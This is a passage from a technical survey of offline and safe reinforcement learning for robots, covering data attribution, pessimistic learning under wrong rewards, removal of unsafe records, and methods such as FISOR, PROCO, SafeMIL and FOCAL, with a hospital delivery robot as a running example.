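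*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both quantities and proves that the first does not in general determine the second, even for someone who knows how the policy would turn out on every possible continuation of the log. Determining the second also requires knowing how future data respond to a changed policy. Logged data can supply this if the policy affects the future only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the log covers the actions that the changed policy would take. In a two-round example, the two quantities have opposite signs, so a record that seems harmful by one measure is helpful by the other. They nearly agree when learning rates are small, because one record then only slightly changes the policy and the later data.

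For policies that learn online, *RL-IF* uses one term to estimate a record's effect through later updates and another to estimate its effect on later data. In tests on the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah, leaving out the second term made almost no difference. The estimates' correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.19 on Ant and 0.22 on HalfCheetah with or without it. The tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training, so changes in the data had little time to build up, and correlations this low leave most of the real effect unexplained.

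Weak scores can still be useful for filtering. Across six tasks, deleting the records with the most harmful scores and retraining on the rest reduced the rollouts needed to reach a given performance by an average of 42.8%. A record's apparent effect can also depend on how many rounds of training are considered. In a simulated moon landing, some records appeared harmful within a single round but proved beneficial over several.

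CUPID's use of rollouts is the simpler of the two cases as long as they are used only to score a fixed set of demonstrations. But if the hospital adds the robot's trial deliveries to the log and repeats the process every month, each deletion also affects what next month's log contains.

### Success is not a measure of cost

All the robot experiments in this section measure task success. Suppose both rollouts in the example with A and B were completed deliveries, but the robot sped past a patient on the second. With a return of 1 for each, A scores (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25 and B scores (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, so B, which mainly supports the dangerous action, now ranks higher. With more rollouts, both scores would shrink towards zero, because a policy that always succeeds cannot improve its success rate, and the ranking would still not reflect the danger.

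The derivation holds for any number assigned to a whole rollout, not only success, so it also works for minus the rollout's cost. If the first delivery has a cost of 0 and the second a cost of 1, A scores −0.05 and B scores −0.25, so B is the one to drop. CUPID could then trace violations to demonstrations as it does failures. None of the papers discussed here does this.

Tracing safety violations to demonstrations would require rollouts that contain violations. If the robot breaks the safety rule on 5% of its trips, 100 trial deliveries will produce about five violations. That is a small sample for such a noisy estimate, but it still exposes people in the corridor to a lot of violations. If violations are much rarer, the trials may contain none, and every demonstration will then get a score of zero.

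Running the trials in a simulator is safe, but it reveals only the hazards that the simulator reproduces. A simulated TuckBox with the old weight distribution would have made sliding look perfectly reliable. Reusing recorded rollouts, as Zhu and colleagues do, is also safe, but a hospital's recordings may contain few violations for the same reason that its trial deliveries would. Influence functions can also show, without any rollouts, which logged transitions an off-policy estimate depends on.

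*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 doctoral thesis that includes the work on CUPID, combines CUPID with tools that operate while the robot is running. One is a monitor that treats inconsistent actions from one moment to the next, or a lack of progress on the task, as signs of approaching failure. It needs no examples of failure, so the hospital could use it to stop a trial delivery early while collecting rollouts for CUPID. But it would be unlikely to stop a robot that drives past patients quickly and smoothly, because the robot's actions are consistent and it is making progress.

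## When cautious training gives safe behaviour despite poor labels

Ranking data by return, success or cost only works if the records of these are correct, but a policy can sometimes perform well even when every reward in its log is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using D4RL's medium log for the one-legged Hopper. They set all rewards to zero, drew them at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true ones. Policies trained on these rewards with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, scored 94.0, 92.3 and 91.5 respectively, compared with 84.8 for the true rewards and an average of 44.3 in the log.

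The policies trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright for almost all of each 1,000-step episode, while the behaviour policy fell after 457 steps on average. Reversing the rewards even penalises staying upright, because the true reward includes a bonus for it.

### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the log, right or wrong, and let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the process that produced the log never takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm approximately solves

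$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0.$$

This has the form of a constrained Markov decision process, but the cost marks departures from the logged data instead of danger. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data the survival instinct.

The constraint comes from how pessimistic algorithms treat missing data. Such an algorithm must find a policy that does well under every reward function that agrees with the log where there is data. One of these functions equals the logged reward $\tilde r$ on the logged data and a large penalty everywhere else, so a policy can do well under it only by staying within that data.

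Ruling out policies that rarely leave the log takes a larger penalty. Suppose a trip lasts $H$ steps, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and leaving the log incurs a single penalty $P$. A policy that never leaves earns at least $-H$. One that leaves with probability $p$ earns at most $H - pP$, so it can be the better choice only if $p \le 2H/P$. For a trip of 120 steps, keeping $p$ at or below 1% takes a penalty of 24,000. Li and colleagues' proof for episodes of fixed length requires a penalty of only 241, because it assumes that any policy that can leave the log does so at least once on average. That assumption fails for an action that leads out of the log one time in a hundred.

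Li and colleagues prove that nine algorithms, including ATAC and the related PSPI, can be made pessimistic enough. Both train the policy against a value function chosen to give low estimates that are consistent with the logged transitions. The nine do not include IQL, CQL or Decision Transformer.

### When staying within the log is enough

Staying within the log is only useful if the log mostly leads to good outcomes. Li and colleagues define this property, positive data bias, by the worst policy that the constrained problem could produce. Let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the policies that come within $\delta$ of solving it, in both reward and constraint. The log is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, for every $\tilde r$ in the set and every $\pi$ in $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$,

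$$V_r^{*} - V_r^{\pi} \le \epsilon + O(\delta),$$

where $V_r^*$ and $V_r^\pi$ are the true expected returns of the best policy and of $\pi$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite, and any reward in the set will do.

A log recorded by an optimal policy has infinite bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by behaving optimally. A log can also have length bias, meaning its longer trajectories are closer to optimal. This happens when someone stops the recording as soon as things go wrong, even if the behaviour policy is poor.

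Li and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that is close to optimal under the true reward and rarely goes outside the logged data, provided the log is large, has a positive bias and covers what the optimal policy does. They describe offline reinforcement learning as doubly robust, because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the bias is positive.

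For safety, they derive a corollary that does not mention rewards at all. The learned policy visits only safe states, with high probability, if two conditions hold:

1. The log covers only safe states.
2. Some safe policy can stay within the log.

The first condition can hold even when the drivers are unsafe. If a technician always grabs the joystick just before the delivery robot hits someone, the log may contain reckless approaches but no collisions. This is useful to a hospital, which cannot ethically record injuries so that a robot can learn to avoid them. But the condition depends on correct safety records. If the proximity sensor failed in March, that month's near-collisions look like safe states in the log.

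The second condition can fail when the log contains too little data. Suppose the hospital deletes every step within half a metre of a person, and the only route to one ward passes a crowded desk. The log then has no complete delivery to that ward, so the robot must at some point take an action that the log doesn't contain, and the corollary no longer applies. The condition is also stricter than requiring a feasible starting state, because the safe policy may use only actions in the log.

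### The grid world with lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid. An agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, 0 for waiting at the key and −0.01 for any other step. The log holds 100 copies of one optimal trajectory and 400 copies of one that touches the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps run out.

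Behaviour cloning copies the more common trajectory and earns −1.19, the return for touching the lava once and taking 19 ordinary steps. The pessimistic algorithm in this test, PEVI, works backwards from the last step. It gives any state without a logged action a value below the lowest possible return, and penalises rare actions. PEVI earns 0.92, the best possible return, with the true rewards and all three kinds of wrong rewards.

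The result with reversed rewards is the most surprising, since touching lava now gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1. If an unlogged state has a value of −10 and we ignore the penalty for rare actions, the lava trajectory is worth about −9, because it earns slightly more than 1 and then stops. The trajectory to the key is worth −0.92. The algorithm chooses the key because the log includes what happens after the agent reaches it.

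The safe result therefore depends largely on the rule for ending a recording. If the agent had walked on through the lava and recording had continued to the last step, both trajectories would lie entirely within the log, and the lava trajectory would have the higher return under the reversed rewards. The example is also unusually favourable, because the log contains only one way to survive.

### Results from 16,000 training runs

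Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on 30 logs, half from D4RL and half from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. The next table gives ATAC's normalised scores on six of the D4RL logs, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Log | Log average | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
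| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The effect is strong on Hopper's medium log, where trajectories end when the robot falls and the score is almost proportional to trajectory length. HalfCheetah has no such length bias, because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. A policy can stay within HalfCheetah's medium-expert log and score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100, so which behaviour it learns depends on the reward. The reward matters less with the expert log, because nearly all the behaviour in it is good.

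Broader logs weaken the effect for a similar reason. The medium-replay logs contain the behaviour of many policies, so a learner can stay within them in many ways, not all of them good. With the true rewards, ATAC did better on the Hopper's medium-replay log than on its medium log, but with wrong rewards it did much worse. So collecting noisy, varied data, as is sometimes advised, helps only if the reward lets the learner choose well among the behaviours in the log. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* found something similar in factory scheduling, where the advantage of random data shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective or the log lacked complete trajectories.

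The Meta-World results also depended on how the recorded trajectories ended. Each log held 10 trajectories from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. Li and colleagues changed the tasks so that an episode ended on success, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever. Failed episodes timed out after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with reversed ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. On the pushing task, reversing the rewards lowered ATAC's success rate from 48% to 27%, still above behaviour cloning's 19%. Without the change to the tasks, every trajectory would last 500 steps and the logs would generally have no positive bias.

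### Differences between algorithms

The policies trained on wrong rewards for the Hopper and Walker2d had another advantage, because Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from their training logs. They did this because a log that includes a fall also includes the state of lying on the ground. To separate the effect of removing falls from the effect of the rewards, they also trained policies on the true rewards without the falls. These are the scores on Walker2d's medium log, with the number of steps the robot stayed upright after training on zero rewards.

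| Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, no falls | Zero rewards, no falls | Steps upright, zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 1,000 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 998 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 831 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 105 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 956 |

Once the falls were removed from the data, CQL did as badly with the true rewards as with zero rewards, so the zero rewards may not be the cause of its poor performance. Li and colleagues suspect that removing the end-of-episode signals makes its training unstable. Whatever the cause, a pessimistic algorithm can still fail to keep a robot upright. Wrong rewards hardly affect Decision Transformer, possibly because it does not explicitly maximise return.

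IQL's results have a simpler explanation than pessimism, at least with zero rewards. If every reward is zero, the value estimates tend towards zero, every advantage is zero, and IQL's weight $\exp(\beta A)$ is 1 for every transition, which makes IQL the same as plain behaviour cloning. Consistent with this, IQL with zero rewards scored 53.1 on the Hopper's medium log and cloning scored 53.3, and both succeeded 59% of the time on Meta-World's reaching task.

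Behaviour cloning lacks the survival instinct because it copies a logged action even if the trajectory ends two steps later. The policy cloned from the medium Hopper log therefore fell after 540 steps. A clone can still be safer if the log contains a rare, terrible action, because a value-based policy trained on a wrong reward might take that action every time.

Li and colleagues trained policies on data with no correct rewards, but they used correct rewards to choose the settings, and a hospital would not have that information. For each log and each kind of wrong reward, they tried up to four settings, ran the policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. They did not tune Decision Transformer. The choice of settings was also noisy. On one Hopper log with random rewards, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs but 58.8 in the final ones.

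### Measuring the bias, and later tests

Li and colleagues propose estimating a log's bias from the true returns of policies trained on the three kinds of wrong rewards:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\ 0\}}.$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. With normalised scores and $\hat J^*$ set to 100, ATAC's results give a bias of about 11.8 for Hopper's medium log and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. The estimated bias also depends on the algorithm. For Walker2d's medium log, it is 3.7 with ATAC and 1.0 with CQL. Estimating the bias requires rollouts of three policies trained on wrong rewards, which a hospital could only do safely in a simulator.

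The finding matters for research on learning rewards from human preferences between trajectory segments, because a policy that does well on a D4RL log may have gained nothing from the learned reward. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built new logs for testing such methods. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their Meta-World logs because policies cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay logs.

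There seems to be no full replication of the original experiments, but two studies of safety-critical tasks are relevant to the argument. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that zero-reward labels affected IQL and CQL much more than BPPO, an algorithm that relies less on bootstrapping. This agrees with the differences between algorithms described above and suggests that not every offline method will tolerate missing rewards.

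In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) trained insulin-dosing policies for simulated patients and found the policies robust to errors in the patients' preference labels. But their method first trains a policy on a reward for avoiding dangerous glucose levels, then keeps the final policy close to it, so the protection against bad labels comes at least partly from a correct safety reward, not from the logged data alone.

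### Removing every unsafe step

Li and colleagues tested the safety corollary on 16 tasks from DSRL in which a simulated point robot or car has to press buttons, move in a circle, reach goals or push objects. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. They compared these with the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task, which used the full log. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

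| Task | ATAC, return | ATAC, cost | PSPI, cost | Best specialised, return | Best specialised, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push 1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Point, goal 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Point, goal 2 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Point, circle 1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Car, circle 2 | 0.64 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 0.66 | 2.53 |

ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 tasks, PSPI on six and the specialised algorithms on seven. This is a good result for ordinary algorithms with such a simple filter, especially since they were compared with the best specialised algorithm for each task. But Li and colleagues also picked the best of four settings for each task by measuring cost and return in the simulator.

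The table's standard of safety is much weaker than the corollary's. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total cost of 34.29 per episode, so even ATAC's best result, 0.51, is a cost of about 17 per episode. The filtered log contained no costs. If the policies had stayed within it, as the theory predicts for a large log and enough pessimism, their costs would have been close to zero.

On the four circle tasks, costs ranged from 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that these logs are hard to learn from, since the specialised algorithms also did poorly. That is only part of the explanation, because one of those algorithms was safe on the point robot's first circle task. Deleting unsafe steps may also leave gaps where the network overestimates value. The theory treats a state-action pair as either in the log or not, but in continuous tasks almost every pair is new, and the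 network has to estimate which pairs are similar enough to logged ones.

This test used the correct rewards, and it used correct costs to decide what to delete, so it does not show that a policy is safe when its safety labels are poor.

### When the log favours the wrong behaviour

The same mechanism can work against the user. Suppose the hospital's software stops recording each trip after 100 seconds to save storage. Fast deliveries take 90 seconds and are logged in full, but careful ones take 120, so their records end before the delivery reaches the ward. A pessimistic algorithm treats the missing end of a careful trip much as PEVI treats the end of a trajectory at the lava.

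Correcting the reward might not help. With complete records, a penalty of 50 for speeding near people would lower the fast trip's return from 110 to 60, below the careful trip's 80. But if the algorithm gives the unrecorded part of the careful trip a value of −500, the whole trip is valued at −600 and the fast one still scores higher. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour when the log's bias conflicts with the user's aims. They give social biases in data as an example that relabelling cannot easily correct.

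Reducing the pessimism may not solve the problem either. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove that a mildly pessimistic value function can generalise worse than a very pessimistic one if its pessimism does not respect the symmetries of the best solution. Which actions are undervalued depends on what the log covers. If the hospital's log has careful trips from the east wing but only fast ones from an identical west wing, the algorithm may undervalue careful driving in the west. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the policy to act consistently in symmetric situations, and tested this with IQL and CQL on a simulated reaching task.

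The hospital can fix the storage-limit problem by recording until the robot arrives, or at least by marking the cut-off as a limit of the recording. It could check for such problems by training a policy on zero rewards with an algorithm such as ATAC and running it in a simulator. If the policy speeds past patients there, the log itself is biased towards speeding, and a better reward may not be enough to stop the speeding.

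## What happens when unsafe behaviour is removed from the log

Deleting every unsafe step from a log can delete the evidence of where danger begins. Suppose a vehicle drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/2a = 100/10 = 10$ metres to stop. Eight metres from the wall and still at full speed, it has not yet violated a safety constraint, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Even with full braking, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at 4.5 m/s.

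If a recording stops before a collision, or someone deletes the collision afterwards, every remaining step looks safe. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that robot logs often stop early because people step in just before a collision. Researchers studying sepsis treatment discuss a similar problem in medicine, which they call medical dead-ends.

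### Feasible states and their value function

A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from it. For a vehicle that cannot steer, the feasible states are those at least $v^2/10$ metres from the wall. At 10 m/s that distance is 10 metres, so a vehicle 8 metres from the wall is in a state that is safe but infeasible.

To find such states, one first gives each state a number $h(s)$, which is −1 if the state is safe and 25 if it is a violation. These are the values that Keswani and colleagues use. The feasible value function is then

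$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t).$$

The value $V_h^*(s)$ measures the worst moment of the trip that starts in $s$, under the policy that makes that moment least bad. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. An ordinary cost value function adds up violations instead, so it measures how many to expect, not whether they can be avoided.

The function can be learned step by step, like any other value function, with the update

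$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a').$$

Suppose the vehicle records ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$. The crash has a value of 25, and the step before it has a value of 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 25 = 24.74. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable crash has a value of $-1 + 26 \times 0.99^k$. At 8 metres, even full braking has a value of about 22, so the update correctly classifies the state as infeasible. The value is lower for states further from the crash, and it falls below zero beyond 324 steps, or 32 seconds.

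Removing the crash leaves a log in which every $h(s)$ is −1, so the update gives 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1 for every state. The vehicle 8 metres from the wall then has the same value as a parked one, and a longer log of the same kind would not change this.

### How FISOR uses feasibility

FISOR, an offline method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, learns this function from the log. It trains the policy to maximise return in feasible states while staying feasible, and to minimise violations in infeasible states. The policy is a diffusion model trained by weighted cloning.

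The minimum over actions is the difficult part of the update, because searching all actions risks extrapolation error. FISOR avoids this with an asymmetric regression that pulls $V_h(s)$ towards the lowest values among the logged actions. With a setting of 0.9, the regression weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates.

The result still depends on the mixture of actions in the log. Suppose every logged action in some state either keeps the agent safe, with a value of −1, or leads to a crash on the next step, with a value of 24.74. The estimate becomes positive once more than about 27% of the logged actions lead to a crash, even though a safe action exists. FISOR then minimises violations in a state where it could have pursued the task.

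When the log contains only safe behaviour, every state appears feasible, so FISOR's only remaining objective is to maximise return. It becomes a form of weighted cloning that favours high returns, much like IQL.

### Seventeen tasks without unsafe data

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the logs for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks from DSRL, then trained policies with six existing methods. They also combined three of those methods with their own, PROCO. In twelve of the tasks, a point robot or a car presses buttons, reaches goals or pushes objects among hazards. In the other five, a simulated animal or robot runs or swims under a speed limit. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total cost of 10 per episode.

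| Method | Average return | Average cost | Safe tasks, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT, a Decision Transformer with a cost target | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| CCAC, which uses pessimistic value estimates | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |
| LSPC, weighted cloning with feasibility values | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CAPS, which switches between several policies | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
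| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

FISOR was safe on none of the tasks, and its average cost was more than twice that of plain cloning. Cloning reproduces cautious trajectories in proportion to their number, whereas FISOR favoured high-return ones without an estimate of the danger. CCAC's three safe policies were of little use because their returns were only 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51.

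### How PROCO replaces the missing violations

PROCO supplies the missing information from a written safety rule and a learned simulator. It works as follows:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep the best five.
2. Give a language model the safety rule in words, together with the meaning of each recorded number. Ask it for a short program that marks unsafe states and is slightly more cautious than the rule.
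3. Check the program. It should mark all of 100 real unsafe samples that were kept back, and between 10% and 30% of the safe log. If it doesn't, report the result to the language model and ask again, up to ten times.
4. Relabel the log with the program.
5. Start from logged states and simulate one step of the current policy with some added noise. Keep only the simulated steps that contain a violation.
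6. Train the safety value function on the relabelled log and the simulated violations, using the worst of the five predictions for each simulated step. Train the policy and its reward estimates on the original log alone.

In one task, the rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model's first program used the exact 0.3 metres for hazards and marked only 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and marked 40%. Xue and colleagues stopped at the third, which used 0.45 metres.

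A safety margin matters because the networks were trained without collisions and may predict them badly. Xue and colleagues prove that the error in the safety value grows with the number of simulated steps between an infeasible state and its violation. A margin reduces that number. Suppose the vehicle's log stops 1 metre from the wall and the program marks everything within 1.5 metres as unsafe. The log now contains states marked unsafe, and the update extends that label back to 8 metres. However, the vehicle must start braking at 11.5 metres instead of 10, and it can never park close to a wall.

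Most of the improvement came from the written rule. When Xue and colleagues relabelled the log without simulation, the average cost fell from 10.70 to 1.27, although the policy was safe on just seven tasks. Adding simulation lowered the average to 0.60. Without the extra caution the average was 1.51, and without the checks it was 1.45. Simulating five steps instead of one raised it to 4.41, because errors built up in the navigation tasks, which are harder to predict.

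So the test does not quite show learning safety without violations, because the 100 unsafe samples helped to check the program and the rule contains knowledge that the log lacks. PROCO also needs the recorded state to include every variable the rule uses. For example, a hospital could not use PROCO to protect patients if its robot's log did not record how close people were.

### The price in return

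Adding PROCO to FISOR reduced the average return from 0.50 to 0.14. On six of the 17 tasks, the return was at most 0.03, close to the lowest in the log. A robot that hardly attempts its task causes few violations, so part of the safety gain may come from inactivity.

PROCO did not always improve safety either. On the Walker task, it raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO cannot make logged states look safer than they did before, but the proof concerns the value estimates, and a policy can still behave worse with more cautious estimates.

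The choice of algorithm also mattered. Xue and colleagues gave the simulated violations to three methods that limit average cost instead of using feasibility. The average cost of one, CPQ, fell from 17.58 to 4.33, but none of the three came close to the limit on average.

### Putting the unsafe records back

Xue and colleagues then restored a random tenth of the unsafe data and repeated the selection three times. FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 6.9. On HalfCheetah, where the only danger is running too fast, the cost dropped from 16.13 to at most 0.02, and the return stayed above 0.9. On the twelve navigation tasks, FISOR remained unsafe every time. A few examples may have been enough on HalfCheetah because a speed limit is a single threshold, whereas navigation hazards can lie in any direction.

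The same records made PROCO slightly less safe. Its average cost rose from 0.60 to about 0.75, and the number of safe tasks fell from 15 to 11 in each of the three selections. Xue and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the policy still partly imitates the log, including the restored unsafe actions. PROCO already had simulated violations to learn from, so the real ones added little to its estimate of danger.

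As Xue and colleagues restored more of the data, PROCO's return hardly changed and its cost rose moderately. FISOR remained much less safe than PROCO while unsafe data were scarce. With all the data restored, FISOR alone had a higher return but also a higher cost than FISOR with PROCO.

Keswani and colleagues also report results for FISOR on full logs, with the same cost limit. Nine of their tasks are among the 17, which allows a rough estimate of the value of the deleted records.

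| Log and method, nine shared tasks | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, FISOR | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Safe-only log, FISOR | 0.53 | 12.5 |
| Safe-only log, FISOR with PROCO | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Deleting the unsafe records raised FISOR's return by 0.20 and multiplied its cost by about 30. As a group, these records therefore have a negative value for return and a large positive value for safety. For behaviour cloning, their value for safety is usually negative. The figures come from two papers with somewhat different training settings, but that difference is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold increase in cost. PROCO restored the safety but less than half of the return, so a written rule only partly substituted for real violations.

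### Why an earlier filtering test looked better

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who removed all steps with a non-zero cost and found that ATAC was safe on nine of 16 tasks. Xue and colleagues also tested 12 of those 16 tasks. The main difference is the cost limit, which was 34.29 per episode for Li and colleagues and 10 for Xue and colleagues. The next table converts the published results to total cost per episode and applies both limits.

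| Method, twelve shared tasks | Average return | Cost per episode | Safe at 34.29 | Safe at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 0.22 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| PSPI | 0.21 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.22 | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.52 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.09 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

With the stricter limit, neither ATAC nor PSPI is safe on any of the twelve tasks. The earlier count looked so much better because it used a looser limit.

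It does not explain why FISOR's cost was three times ATAC's, which probably has more to do with the algorithms. FISOR had lost its only safeguard and optimised for return, whereas ATAC and PSPI begin with 100,000 steps of cloning and remain pessimistic about whatever is missing from the log. Yet ATAC and PSPI had nearly the same return as cloning and only slightly lower cost, even though Li and colleagues tuned them in the simulator, so pessimism seems to have added little protection beyond imitation on these logs.

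In theory, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids states from which every continuation leaves the log, such as 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. In practice, a network may treat a position 0.9 metres from the wall much like the logged position at 1 metre, so the algorithm does not penalise it for being outside the log.

How the software handles gaps in the log could also matter. When someone deletes an unsafe step, the step before it leads to a state for which the log contains no action. If the software marks that state as the end of an episode, the learner counts lost reward as the only consequence of going there. Otherwise, the learner relies on its network's guess about what follows. Neither team reports how it marked these gaps, so the published results can't show how much they contributed. Training ATAC and FISOR on the same filtered log and with the same cost limit, using each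 kind of marking, would settle the question.

### Learning from trajectories marked as bad

One can use unsafe records as negative examples instead of deleting them. A hospital may have a few trips that led to complaints, thousands that nobody has reviewed, and no recorded cost for individual steps. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) learn a cost function from this kind of data.

SafeMIL compares groups of trajectories, called bags. One bag contains only trajectories marked as bad, and the other is a random sample of unlabelled ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is acceptable, a random bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one acceptable trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha = 0.3$ and $K = 10$, this probability is 97%. SafeMIL therefore trains a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1, so that trajectories in the bad bag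 have a higher average total cost than those in the random bag.

The proof that the bad bag has a higher cost than the random bag assumes that all bad trajectories cost about the same. Suppose their average cost is 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and the random bag contains nine of them and one trajectory with no cost. The bad bag then has the higher average cost only about two times in three. Training can still succeed because it compares many bags and because most random bags contain more than one acceptable trajectory.

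The policy then clones the unlabelled trajectories, each with the weight

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the learned cost. With $\beta = 2$, a trip with a predicted cost of 2 has about 150 times the weight of one with a predicted cost of 12. The policy never imitates the trajectories marked as bad, which serve only to teach the cost function. In tests on DSRL tasks, SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method.

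SafeMIL gives each trip a single weight. In a later method, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use the learned cost to correct individual actions. OSIL also compares bad trajectories with unlabelled ones, and in addition trains its network to represent steps from the same short stretch of a trajectory in a similar way. It then learns a value function for future cost and solves

$$\min_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \le b.$$

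The first expression is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled data, and the second limits the expected future cost from the starting states. The method assumes that all the demonstrations have high returns, so it stays close to them instead of using a reward. In the vehicle example, SafeMIL would give less weight to the whole trip that ended at the wall, whereas OSIL could learn that the cost comes from braking late and change that decision.

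On speed-limit and navigation tasks, OSIL learned policies that were nearly 2.8 times better on safety than those from the best competing method. Burnwal and colleagues report that both methods meet their cost constraints without losing return. But like Demo-SCORE's classifier, both can treat something that merely accompanies danger as its cause. For example, if most complaints come from the night shift, they can treat dark corridors as the cause.

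### FOCAL: different uses for different steps

When the log records costs, an algorithm can handle each step separately. FOCAL, a method by Keswani and colleagues, learns the same kind of feasible value function as FISOR and then sorts the logged steps.

| State | Logged action | Use in training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Keeps the violation avoidable | Imitate, with a shift towards higher return |
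| Feasible | Makes a violation unavoidable | None |
| Infeasible | Cannot prevent the violation | Imitate, with a shift towards lower estimated danger |

At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, the vehicle can still stop if it brakes at once. If it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, it reaches 9.5 metres and the crash becomes unavoidable. FOCAL excludes this decision from the policy's training but keeps it in the training of the value function, where it helps locate the boundary. It also excludes steps for which the two value estimates contradict each other.

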